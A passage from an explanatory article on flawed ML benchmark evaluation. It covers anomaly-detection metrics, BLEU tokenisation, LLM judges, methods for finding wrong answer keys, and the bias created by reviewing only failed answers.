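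### What replaced point adjustment

Kim et al. proposed a stricter version, PA%K, which credits the whole segment only if the detector flags at least K% of it. With K at 20, the random detector in the example would need 20 hits in a segment of 100, but it averages five. It almost never reaches 20, so its F1 falls back to 0.05. For cases in which one warning per anomaly is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score, which measures recall by segment and precision by point. Crediting a whole segment for one hit therefore raises recall but not precision. The random detector would score about 0.10.

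Newer work often uses VUS-PR, which averages the area under the precision–recall curve over several tolerance widths around each anomaly. It is the main metric of TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark. *PaAno* (2026), a paper on a new detector, used it to tune its own method and 46 others.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the replacements by giving them detectors with no skill, such as random noise and random walks. The main test used 250 series, each with one anomaly. Lyu counted how often a no-skill detector reached 90% of the best score from six real ones, first with a single attempt and then with the best of several:

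| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 (credits flags near an anomaly) | 11% of series | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC (like VUS-PR, but based on AUC) | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

The replacements work with a single attempt, but the AUC-based metrics become unreliable with many, because it is easy to score well by chance on a series with one short anomaly. A random walk scores well if it happens to be high at the right moment, and ten of the 41 attempts are random walks. VUS-PR is harder to score well on by chance because the median series is only 0.34% anomalous, so nearly everything a random detector flags is a false alarm.

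Lyu uses the best of many attempts to model researchers who try several random seeds and report the best result. This is somewhat harsh, because Lyu picks the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who picks one seed for a whole benchmark would benefit less, since good and bad luck on different series would partly cancel out. The results also vary between datasets. Random detectors hardly ever succeeded on one of the five other benchmarks, while on another even VUS-PR reached 25% with 41 attempts.

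*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) still lists point adjustment among widely used metrics that reward random predictions. According to *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, a 2026 conference paper, it remains unclear which detectors are best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

### The same translation with different scores

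Normalising text before a comparison can change a score by more than the improvement a paper reports, even though it doesn't give the system any answers. BLEU, for many years the main metric in machine translation, rates a translation from 0 to 100 by counting how many of its words and short phrases also occur in a human reference translation. Before counting, a program splits both texts into tokens, and the number of possible matches depends on whether it treats "rich-text" as one token or several.

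*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored the output of one translation system using several common ways of preparing the text. The German-to-English score ranged from 31.2 to 33.0, and the average spread across 12 language directions was about one point. Readers can't correct for this by adding a constant, because the official scoring script's tokeniser gave the highest score for German to English and the lowest for English to Russian. Ignoring capital letters added up to 1.3 points more.

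Some preprocessing is clearly a mistake. Translation systems of the time often replaced rare words with a placeholder to keep their vocabulary small. If a researcher's script does the same to the reference translation, the system gets credit for producing the placeholder. In English-to-Finnish translation, this raises the score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post didn't show that anyone had published such a score, but he admitted that an early version of his own workflow had altered the reference and shifted scores by half a point.

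Published papers rarely gave enough detail to show what preprocessing they had used. Post examined seven influential papers and couldn't determine the settings of four. One popular English–German test set also existed in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, because the organisers removed about 10% of the data after discovering problems and later restored it. Many researchers didn't know there were two versions.

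Post's remedy was a program, SacreBLEU, that downloads the reference translations itself, so users never handle them. It also prints a line recording the test set, tokeniser and other settings. This makes scores comparable but doesn't ensure that the settings suit the text. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as `HAMBURG1*`. SacreBLEU's default tokeniser splits off the asterisk and counts it as a word, so two unrelated signs with asterisks partly match. One gloss sentence scores 25.61 with the default tokeniser and 10.18 without it. A single sentence exaggerates the difference, but the default is wrong for any text in this notation.

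### A judge that can't follow the answer

Language models can now judge free-form answers by comparing them with a reference, which avoids many of the problems of exact matching. The result then depends on whether the judge interprets the answer correctly. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems that comes with a small judge model, Omni-Judge.

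First they revised the problems. A mathematician read all of them twice, edited 647 (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as non-standard. The edits repaired formatting and restored missing information. The tags mark problems that don't suit a comparison with a short reference answer:

- 115 ask for a proof, but the reference may be only a phrase such as "Proven".
- 61 come with an image, which text-only models can't see.
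- 54 ask for an estimate, for which the original contest gave partial credit.
- 25 are unusable, for example because they are empty or contain their own solution.

Some problems have two tags. The revised set, Omni-MATH-2, keeps all 4,428 problems, and a filtered version leaves out the tagged ones. Ballon and colleagues ran five leading models of late 2025 on the 4,181 filtered problems, and had Omni-Judge and a newer model, GPT-5 mini, grade the same answers:

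| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% (1st) | 86.9% (2nd) |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% (2nd) | 84.5% (3rd) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% (3rd) | 89.9% (1st) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% (4th) | 83.0% (4th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% (5th) | 79.3% (5th) |

Gemini trailed Kimi by 3.6 points with one judge and led by 3.1 with the other. The judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did.

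Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases the problem or its reference answer was flawed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it treated equal expressions as different. In one case it rejected $\frac{3+\sqrt{93}}{6}$ because the reference answer was written as $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\sqrt{93}}{6}$.

The 96.4% is a share of the disagreements, which make up only 8% of GPT-5's answers, so Omni-Judge was probably wrong on about 7% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake. GPT-5's two scores are only about one point apart despite the 338 disagreements, so Omni-Judge must have rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Hundreds of grading errors can therefore largely cancel out and barely change the score. The mathematicians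 didn't audit the other four models' answers, so the case for Gemini's first place depends on GPT-5 mini being about as reliable on those.

A better judge is also more likely to mark a correct answer wrong when the reference answer is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ such that $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including $(9, 2)$, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer. GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to trust the reference, marked it wrong, while Omni-Judge marked it right through faulty reasoning. Ballon and colleagues had revised the questions but had not systematically checked the reference answers.

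### Checks that a reader can run

To test whether a procedure leaks labels, researchers can assign the labels to the cases at random before any preprocessing, then rerun everything, including the oversampling, normalisation and split. A sound procedure should then do no better than chance. If the AUC is still 0.95, as it was on Vandewiele and colleagues' random noise, the procedure is leaking labels.

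Readers who have only the published figures can check whether those figures are possible, as *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) does for the preterm studies. Suppose a paper reports detecting 96% of the preterm births in the database. The database contains 38, and detecting 36 gives 94.7% while detecting 37 gives 97.4%, so no whole number gives 96%. If invented cases raised the total to 262, detecting 252 would give 96%. Averaging over ten test parts can also produce other values, so a conclusive check has to consider every way the researchers could have divided the cases. A figure that passes this check could still come from an unsound procedure.

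**For adjusted predictions, score a random detector.** Run random flags through the same scorer at several rates and compare the best result with the published one. For point adjustment, a reader can do this without any data. If a series has $N$ points, of which $A$ are anomalous in segments of length $L$, and the detector flags a share $q$ at random, the average counts are

$$TP = A\left(1-(1-q)^L\right), \qquad FP = q\,(N-A), \qquad FN = A\,(1-q)^L$$

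Putting these into the F1 formula gives a good approximation of the random score. A published F1 of 0.80 would look impressive against a random score of 0.05 but not against one of 0.77.

Researchers can check the effect of normalisation or a judge by scoring the saved outputs again with a second tokeniser or judge, without rerunning the models. If the two scorers disagree on more items than the number separating the leading systems, the ranking may depend on the scorer, and someone should read a sample of the disagreements. They should also read some items on which the scorers agree, because both can make the same mistake. For example, GPT-5 correctly replied that 28 of the Omni-MATH problems with missing images lacked the information needed to solve them, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong.

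## How are wrong labels found?

Rereading every item is slow. MMLU's test set alone has over 14,000 questions, and few people can judge both econometrics and anatomy. Auditors therefore usually read only the items that a program flags as suspicious. Flag precision, the share of flagged items that prove to be flawed, measures how well this uses the auditors' time. Recall, the share of all flawed items that the program flags, is harder to measure because it also depends on errors that nobody may have found.

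### Confident learning

Confident learning checks labels against a classifier's predictions. Because the classifier also makes mistakes, the method counts a disagreement only when the classifier gives its prediction an unusually high probability. The following example uses ten photographs labelled "cat" or "dog".

The auditor first needs predictions from a classifier that hasn't trained on the photo in question, because a classifier can memorise a wrong label and then agree with it. The usual solution is to split the data into parts, train on all but one, predict the part left out, and repeat until every photo has a prediction:

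| Photo | Label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | cat | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 4 | cat | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | cat | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 6 | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 7 | dog | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 8 | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | dog | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 | dog | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Each class then gets its own threshold, which is the average probability that the classifier gives the class on photos carrying that label. If $X_j$ is the set of photos labelled $j$ and $\hat{p}_j(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $j$ for photo $x$, the threshold is

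$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}_j(x)$$

The threshold is 0.70 for cats and 0.65 for dogs. A class gets a lower threshold if the classifier's confidence is generally lower for it, so the auditor doesn't mistake this for a sign that a particular label is wrong.

Next, the auditor counts the photos whose probability for some class reaches that class's threshold. Photo 9 counts for neither class. "Cat" is slightly more probable, but its probability of 0.55 is below the "cat" threshold of 0.70.

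| | Confidently cat | Confidently dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cat | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled dog | 1 | 3 |

Scaling each row to total five, the number of photos with that label, changes the second row to 1.25 and 3.75. The disagreements then add up to 2.25 of the ten photos, an estimated error rate of 22.5%.

Finally, the auditor ranks the photos from lowest to highest by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Photo 5 comes first at −0.90, then photo 10 at −0.50 and photo 9 at −0.10. The estimated number of errors is 2.25, so the method flags the first two photos, and a person looks at them.

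Northcutt and colleagues used this method in their 2021 search of ten test sets. They showed each flagged item to five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, along with the original label, the classifier's alternative and examples of both classes. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the original label. For the two largest datasets, they checked only a sample of the flagged items.

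| Dataset | Flags checked | Flags upheld | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
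| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, the workers upheld 51% of the flags. The average error rate of 3.3% is a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged items. For ImageNet, one of the full relabellings that Guo used gives an error rate of 11.1%, nearly twice the ImageNet rate found here. The two studies defined errors differently, but confident learning probably missed a large share of ImageNet's errors.

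Upholding a flag doesn't always produce a better label. Of ImageNet's 2,916 errors, a majority of workers chose the classifier's alternative for only 1,428. A majority saw both classes in 597 images and neither in 293, and no answer had a majority for the other 598.

The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends on the class and not on the individual picture. A picture of a tiger is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player", but every picture of a tiger is assumed equally likely to be mislabelled. The method can wrongly flag unusual pictures, such as a correctly labelled photo of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit.

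Confident learning also requires each class to mean the same thing in every item. Option A in a question about glucose is unrelated to option A in a question about trade, so exam-style benchmarks need another approach.

### Questions on which weak models do better

Public leaderboards hold the results of dozens of models on the same questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) search these results for questions that strong models tend to fail and weak ones tend to pass.

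They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. Suppose the average captures everything that the results can reveal about a model's ability. It then can't matter which questions a model got right, only how many. Compare a model that passes question $j$ and fails question $k$ with one that does the reverse. Their totals are equal, so the relative likelihood of the two patterns must be the same at every level of ability:

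$$\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\cdot\frac{1-p_k}{p_k} = \text{constant}$$

Here $p_j$ is the chance of passing question $j$. If results on different questions are also independent once ability is fixed, this leads to the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ passes question } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

Each model has a single ability $\theta_i$ and each question a single difficulty $z_j$, so a more able model has a better chance on every question. A question with a wrong key tends to break this pattern, as in this made-up example with five models:

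| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Correlation with total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | |
| Sound question | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | +0.87 |
| Question with a wrong key | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | −0.58 |

Truong and colleagues use three statistics, one of which is the correlation in the last column. The second, the tetrachoric correlation, assumes that a hidden continuous quantity lies behind each pass or fail and estimates how strongly those quantities correlate for two questions. For each question, they average this correlation over all the other questions. The third, the scalability coefficient, adds up a question's covariances with the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce. Under the Rasch model, none of the three should be negative, apart from sampling noise.

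Truong and colleagues took the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations from each of nine benchmarks and gave them to suitable reviewers, including two medical professionals for the medical tests and a native speaker for a Thai exam. On the benchmark where this method was most precise, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) were flawed.

The three statistics were tested on GSM8K, a school mathematics test in which earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid (8.8%, although the paper elsewhere gives the rate as about 5%). All three did better than looking for questions on which models disagree, but each missed errors that another caught. Flagging a question when any one statistic was unusual found the most errors in the end, while requiring all three to be unusual gave fewer false alarms early on. A reviewer who checked the flagged questions also found 16 flawed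 ones that the earlier reviewers had missed.

The paper also uses GSM8K to show why revision matters. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before the revision and the second-highest after it. This change in rank isn't evidence that the three statistics work, because a model can be rescored on a revised benchmark without them.

This method can expose faults in the scorer, which a review of the answer key cannot. For a GSM8K question about what Peter paid for popsicles and ice cream, the scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". People examined the first 100 questions as scored on HELM, Stanford's leaderboard, and judged 30 invalid. Of those, 28 had scoring faults and only one had a wrong key.

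The team also gave OpenAI's o1 model the same 100 questions to review, along with the answer key and several models' answers. Both the paper and a summary by the Stanford AI Lab report 98% precision. But with 30 invalid questions, a single false alarm would lower precision to 97% at best, so 98% can't be the precision of one run. It may be the share of all 100 verdicts that were correct.

Finding wrong labels from response patterns requires many models, preferably unrelated ones. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations, which rules out the method for most new benchmarks. The assumption that a test measures a single ability can also fail. If a test mixes two skills and models that are good at one tend to be bad at the other, sound questions can have negative correlations.

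Correlation can't reveal a wrong label on a question that every model fails, because the scores on that question don't vary. Yet such questions are especially likely to have wrong labels, as on ImageNet. Guo found the same on VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, where ten people answered each question. At most three of the ten gave the official answer for 13% of all questions, but for 53% of those that every model failed.

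### When every model rejects the key

A simple way to cover that blind spot is to look for questions where all models choose the same answer but the key lists another. Yue and Vance used this method in the December 2026 MMLU study described earlier, with four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes, an expert review, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had already found errors in 34 of the 69 disputed questions. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six unresolved.

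At least 63 of the 69 flagged keys were wrong, a precision of 91%. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of those 63 cases. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, the experts chose an option that was neither the key nor the models' answer. Recall was much lower, at 40%, because the 12 models unanimously rejected only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that the expert review had found.

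Agreement among models was a less reliable sign of a wrong label in the medical audit in *From Small to Large*. On 94 questions that all 12 models failed, at least eight models gave the same answer. The auditor and the second reviewer, both language models, rejected the key in 59 of these cases (63%), and the reviewer's own answer matched the models' shared answer in only 45. The condition for agreement was looser than on MMLU, and the questions were harder.

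That audit's design is worth copying. The auditor didn't see any model's answers, and the researchers mixed in 60 questions that all 12 models had solved, without telling the auditor which they were. These questions would have made it easy to spot an auditor that objected to everything. The 125 objections that stood all concerned other questions, each of which at least one model had failed.

#### Models make the same mistakes

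When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, this is good evidence that the key is wrong only if models rarely make the same mistake. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have wrong keys, and three models each get 80% of the questions right. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be right on about 15 of the 30 wrongly keyed questions, and they will pick the same wrong option on only about one of the other 970. Flagging every question where all three agree on an answer other than the key would therefore flag about 16 questions, about 15 of which have wrong keys.

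If the models instead have the same accuracy but all agree on the right answer to 65% of questions and on a wrong answer to 5%, they will flag about 20 of the wrong keys and about 49 correct ones. Flag precision then drops from 94% to 29%.

Real models do share mistakes. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the figure was 26–27%. That baseline is a little low, because two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but even a third is only about half the observed rate.

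However, part of this agreement may come from wrong keys, since two models that give the same correct answer to a wrongly keyed question also count as "both wrong". The audit found 134 questions (8.9%) on which all the readable answers matched one another but not the key. Degtiarev and colleagues call them candidates because nobody has yet checked which are label errors and which are shared mistakes.

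A single model can also agree with itself and be wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had small open models answer medical questions eight times each and looked at the cases where all eight answers matched:

| Model | Benchmark | Unanimous answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | MedQA | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro, medicine | 17.7% |
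| Qwen3-8B | MedMCQA | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | MedXpertQA, expert level | 79.0% |

Eight samples from one model are much weaker evidence than answers from 12 separate models, and some of these "wrong" answers may be correct, with the error in the answer key. But the increase from 13.4% to 79.0% shows that the value of agreement depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. Consensus probably did so well on MMLU because leading models now make few mistakes there that they could share.

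Wang and colleagues then searched for documents that contradicted each unanimous answer and asked the model again with those documents in the prompt. On the first three benchmarks, Qwen3-8B changed 14.0–26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers and 3.3–5.5% of its right ones. An auditor could use this as a further test before sending an item to a person, but only as a partial one, since the model kept at least 73.5% of its wrong answers on each benchmark. Some models also change their answers too easily. A third model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers, but also up to 28.3% of its right ones.

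Models from different companies can make similar mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. An auditor should therefore use questions with trusted answer keys to measure how often the chosen models make the same mistakes.

### Agents that test a label

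The methods so far infer errors from predictions and scores. An AI agent can instead examine the label itself, which is especially useful when the label is code. Jin and Zhu built SAR-Agent to check the gold queries in text-to-SQL benchmarks. Its flags were the starting point for the BIRD and Spider error rates given earlier.

The agent, which runs on OpenAI's o3, receives the question, any background note, the gold query and a description of the database. It writes a small query to test one aspect of the gold query, runs it on the database and reads the result. It uses all earlier results to choose the next test. After at most 30 rounds, it writes a report with its verdict on the question and the gold query, its reasons and, if it found an error, a corrected query.

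Access to the data matters because the documentation can be wrong too. The documentation for one BIRD database lists the column `rtype` as "unuseful", but its contents distinguish schools from school districts, so answering a question about schools requires it. In another database, a gold query for an event's budget is correct only if each event has one budget row. An agent can check this by counting the rows. Some events have several, so the query should have summed them.

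Two of the researchers judged each flag independently, and the whole team of four settled disagreements. They upheld 83% of the flags on BIRD Mini-Dev and 89% on Spider 2.0-Snow. They had built the agent and could read its reasons before deciding, which may have made them somewhat more likely to agree with it.

SAR-Agent also found 85.7% of the 161 BIRD errors that a separate team of SQL experts had listed. In total it found 41.6% more errors than that team, which implies that it found about 228 of the 263 errors Jin and Zhu eventually counted.

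Agents can audit other kinds of task in much the same way. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the agent one set of instructions for tasks with a record of a model's attempt and another for tasks without one. Under both, the agent must judge the task, not the model, and report a fault only if the evidence supports it. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15. But the agents' confidence ratings were not calibrated, so a reviewer can't safely read only the findings marked as certain.

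#### Comparing flag precision

A precision of 83% sounds better than 15%, but it depends on how many errors there are to find. If half of a benchmark's labels are wrong, flags placed at random will be right half the time. The last column below divides flag precision by the error rate of the whole benchmark:

| Method | Benchmark | Flag precision | Error rate | Precision relative to random flags |
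|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | MNIST | 15% | 0.15% | 100 times |
| Confident learning | ImageNet | 54% | 11.1% | 5 times |
| Agreement of 12 models | MMLU | 91% | 2.1% | 43 times |
| SAR-Agent | BIRD Mini-Dev | 83% | 52.8% | 1.6 times |
| SAR-Agent | Spider 2.0-Snow | 89% | 62.8% | 1.4 times |

The ratios are rough, and those for MNIST and MMLU are probably too high because the known error rates there are minimums. No method could exceed a ratio of 1.9 on BIRD, so SAR-Agent's ratio there doesn't make it a poor tool. The ratios suggest, however, that its precision would be lower on a cleaner benchmark. The figures imply that it wrongly flags about one in five sound BIRD items. At that rate, most of its flags on a benchmark with 5% errors would be false alarms.

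### Faults in the audit itself

An audit is also a program that produces numbers, and its faults can be as hard to see as those of a benchmark. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the mistakes in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. Theirs was not a label audit. They edited the questions and checked whether two small models' scores changed when they should and stayed the same when they shouldn't. They found five kinds of failure:

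- **Edits that never reached the model.** The program changed how answer options were labelled, but the scoring code built its own prompts and ignored the change. For two benchmarks, the "edited" prompts were all identical to the originals, so the models appeared perfectly stable.
- **Unreadable answers.** A pattern for extracting answers could read only 44% of one model's replies on TruthfulQA, and the program marked the other 56% wrong.
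- **Scoring that didn't follow the benchmark's rules.** One model scored 0.99 on a test of social stereotypes, which looked like excellent fairness. The program had loaded the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the score meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype.
- **Broken pairing.** The program resampled original and edited questions separately when calculating margins of error, although each edited question belonged with its original.
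- **A measure that didn't suit the test.** One model's answers didn't change at all when the people in the questions changed. On a test designed to detect bias, this could mean that the model was fair or that the test was broken.

The team introduced one scoring fault while repairing the first problem on this list. The new code searched for two words among the model's 50 most probable next words. It usually found neither and defaulted to the more common label. The results looked plausible, and the team noticed the fault only when they inspected the probabilities.

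None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks that Li and colleagues propose, and none could have, because they had not fully implemented two of the checks. The evidence comes from one project, and they don't claim that it applies to other kinds of audit. Still, their main recommendation, to publish a log of every fault, seems sensible for any audit. The log would record how someone found each fault, what it would have led a reader to believe, and how much the repair changed the result.

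Label audits have had similar trouble. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program filled in some of the models' answers from the answer key, which made the models appear to agree with the key. Fixing this multiplied the number of unanimous objections by 11, so the faulty version would have found only about 12 of the 134.

### What people still add

Human reviewers can look for evidence outside the item. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) compared 27 questions with the contracts, forum posts and other material behind them. It found 14 defective, upheld the key for ten and left three as borderline. According to one question's key, a contract did not grant rights to user guides and manuals, but the contract explicitly granted rights to "Documentation". Another question depended on a redacted exhibit, so agreement among models could not have settled it.

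Human reviewers may also recognise how an error arose. A question in the Thai exam asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but seven is not among the options. The Thai reviewer saw that the numeral for three, ๓, closely resembles the one for seven, ๗, and that the software used to read the scanned exam had probably confused them. A model could have reported that no option was right, but the reviewer's explanation shows how to repair the question and what to look for in the others.

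Software engineers had a similar advantage over the agents in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, where they objected to weak tests more often. But people also make mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found pictures for which all five workers had agreed on a new label that was still wrong.

Human review is especially useful when a finding depends on why an answer failed. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), an automated inspector and native speakers of 11 languages reviewed models' reasoning errors. They largely agreed on which answers were wrong, but the inspector attributed 66.2% of the failures to one kind of reasoning breakdown and the native speakers only 36.6%. The inspector at first seemed biased against weak models. A second round of human review showed that much of the gap came from an item whose question and reference answer contradicted each other. The models had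 solved the question as written, and the inspector had recorded their correct reasoning as a breakdown.

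## Can correcting labels bias the result?

Most of the audits described so far start from answers that a scorer marked wrong. Wrong keys are easiest to find among these answers, but a reviewer who checks no others can only raise a model's score. The corrected score can be too high even if every correction is right, because answers wrongly marked correct are never reviewed.

### Reviewing only the failures

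Suppose a model passes 160 of 200 items, a score of 80%. Its developer reviews the 40 failures and finds 12 where the model was right and the answer key was wrong. Correcting those 12 labels raises the score to 172/200, or 86%.

Nobody has checked the 160 passes. Some may be undeserved, because a wrong answer matched a wrong key or a weak test let a faulty patch through. If six are undeserved, the correct score is (160 + 12 − 6)/200, or 83%, so the developer's correction raised the score by twice as much as it should have.

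Whether six is realistic depends on the test. On a four-option exam where the model's mistakes are random, if wrong keys caused 12 right answers to be marked wrong, there are about 14 wrong keys in all. The model got the other two questions wrong, and a random mistake matches the wrong key one time in three, so the expected number of undeserved passes is below one. The bias becomes serious when a model tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators, as some text-to-SQL systems did, or when the scorer accepts wrong answers, as the weak tests in SWE-Bench Pro did.

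Auditing every pass would remove the bias, but most items are passes, so it costs far more than auditing the failures. A random sample of the passes is cheaper. Say the developer draws 80 of the 160 and finds three undeserved ones. Each sampled pass stands for two, so the estimate for all 160 is six. In general, if a model passes $P$ of $n$ items, reviewers overturn $c$ failures, and a sample of $m$ passes contains $u$ undeserved ones, the corrected score is

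$$\hat{s} = \frac{P + c - \frac{P}{m}\,u}{n} = \frac{160 + 12 - 2 \times 3}{200} = 83\%$$

The sample adds a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. A smaller sample can miss undeserved passes entirely. If ten of the 160 passes were undeserved, raising the score by five points, a random sample of 40 of the passes would miss all ten about one time in twenty.

### Reviewing one model's failures and not another's

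One-sided review does more harm in a comparison. Suppose two models, P and Q, each score 80% on the same 200 items, and the key has 18 errors:

| Wrong keys | Model P's answer | Model Q's answer | Found by reviewing P's failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 6 | Right | Matches the key | Yes |
| 6 | Matches the key | Right | No |

With all 18 keys corrected, each model gains 12 marks and loses six, so both score 83%. If a reviewer instead reads only P's failures, corrects the 12 wrong keys found there and rescores both models against the new key, P rises to 86%. Q gains six marks, loses six and stays at 80%. The two equally good models end up six points apart, even though both were scored against the same key.

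Rescoring every model is therefore necessary but not enough. In this example, also reading Q's failures would uncover all 18 errors. It would not uncover wrong keys that both models matched, so the reviewer still needs to read a sample of passes to find those.

Something similar happened on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can rerun the code of published scientific papers and answer questions about the results. In December 2025 its makers announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the researcher Nicholas Carlini had run Claude Opus 4.5 with a new scaffold, scored 78% and reported several grading errors. The makers had set the range of acceptable answers for each task by running it three times themselves. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, only that number was accepted, and a difference in the last decimal place counted as a failure.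 Other tasks were vague and had more than one valid reading. The makers read Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks and accepted them all. They also removed a task whose data had disappeared from the web. These changes raised the score to 95%.

The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows both an automatic score (77.78%) and a manual score (95.5%) for Opus 4.5, but only automatic scores for the other entries. The runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold, scored 62.22%. Opus 4.5 leads it by about 16 points on automatic grading, and by about 33 if Opus 4.5's manual score is used instead. Even if Sonnet 4.5 gained all eight regraded tasks, it would reach only about 80%, so Opus 4.5's first place looks safe, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

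The makers have a reasonable explanation for why nobody had noticed the errors. When they built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, and few got far enough for a correct answer to be rejected on a technicality. If so, weak entries would gain little from regrading, but the explanation is less convincing for an agent that scores 62%. The makers also recommend checking a benchmark's last unsolved tasks by hand, which is good advice but misses wrong answers that were marked correct. Their own post mentions TauBench, another agent benchmark, whose scorer counted empty responses as successes, an error that reviewing failures would not have exposed.

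#### The Dutch word puzzles

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, ran into the same unfairness and tried to repair it. Each of their 200 test puzzles gives three clues to one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a legal profession all point to *advocaat*. The scorer accepts only the intended word, so a different word that also fits all three clues counts as wrong.

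To understand the mistakes, they read every answer marked wrong from three models and from the best human who had attempted the whole test:

| | Answers marked wrong | Correct after all |
|---|---|---|
| Fietje 2 Instruct (a small Dutch model) | 188 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 3 |
| Human | 79 | 1 |

Crediting only these answers would have added 1.5 points to each GPT model on that run, half a point to the human and nothing to the other models, whose answers nobody had read. Van Noord and Voors realised that this was unfair, but their experiments had produced 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to read. They instead checked the 532 unread answers that had come up at least six times and found that only three deserved credit. They added these to the four distinct alternatives from the first check and rescored every experiment with the longer key, which barely changed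 the scores.

The remedy can miss an unusual answer that only one model gives, and not consistently, because it falls below the threshold of six. Strong models may be the most likely to find such answers. More than a tenth of Sol's supposed mistakes were correct, compared with three of the 532 common ones. Sol scores 88.8% and the best open model 39.3%, so a few missed alternatives wouldn't affect the main finding, but they could affect a comparison between two strong models. Undeserved passes are less of a concern than on most tests because a model has to produce the exact intended word, with no options to choose from.

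### When models rewrite the key

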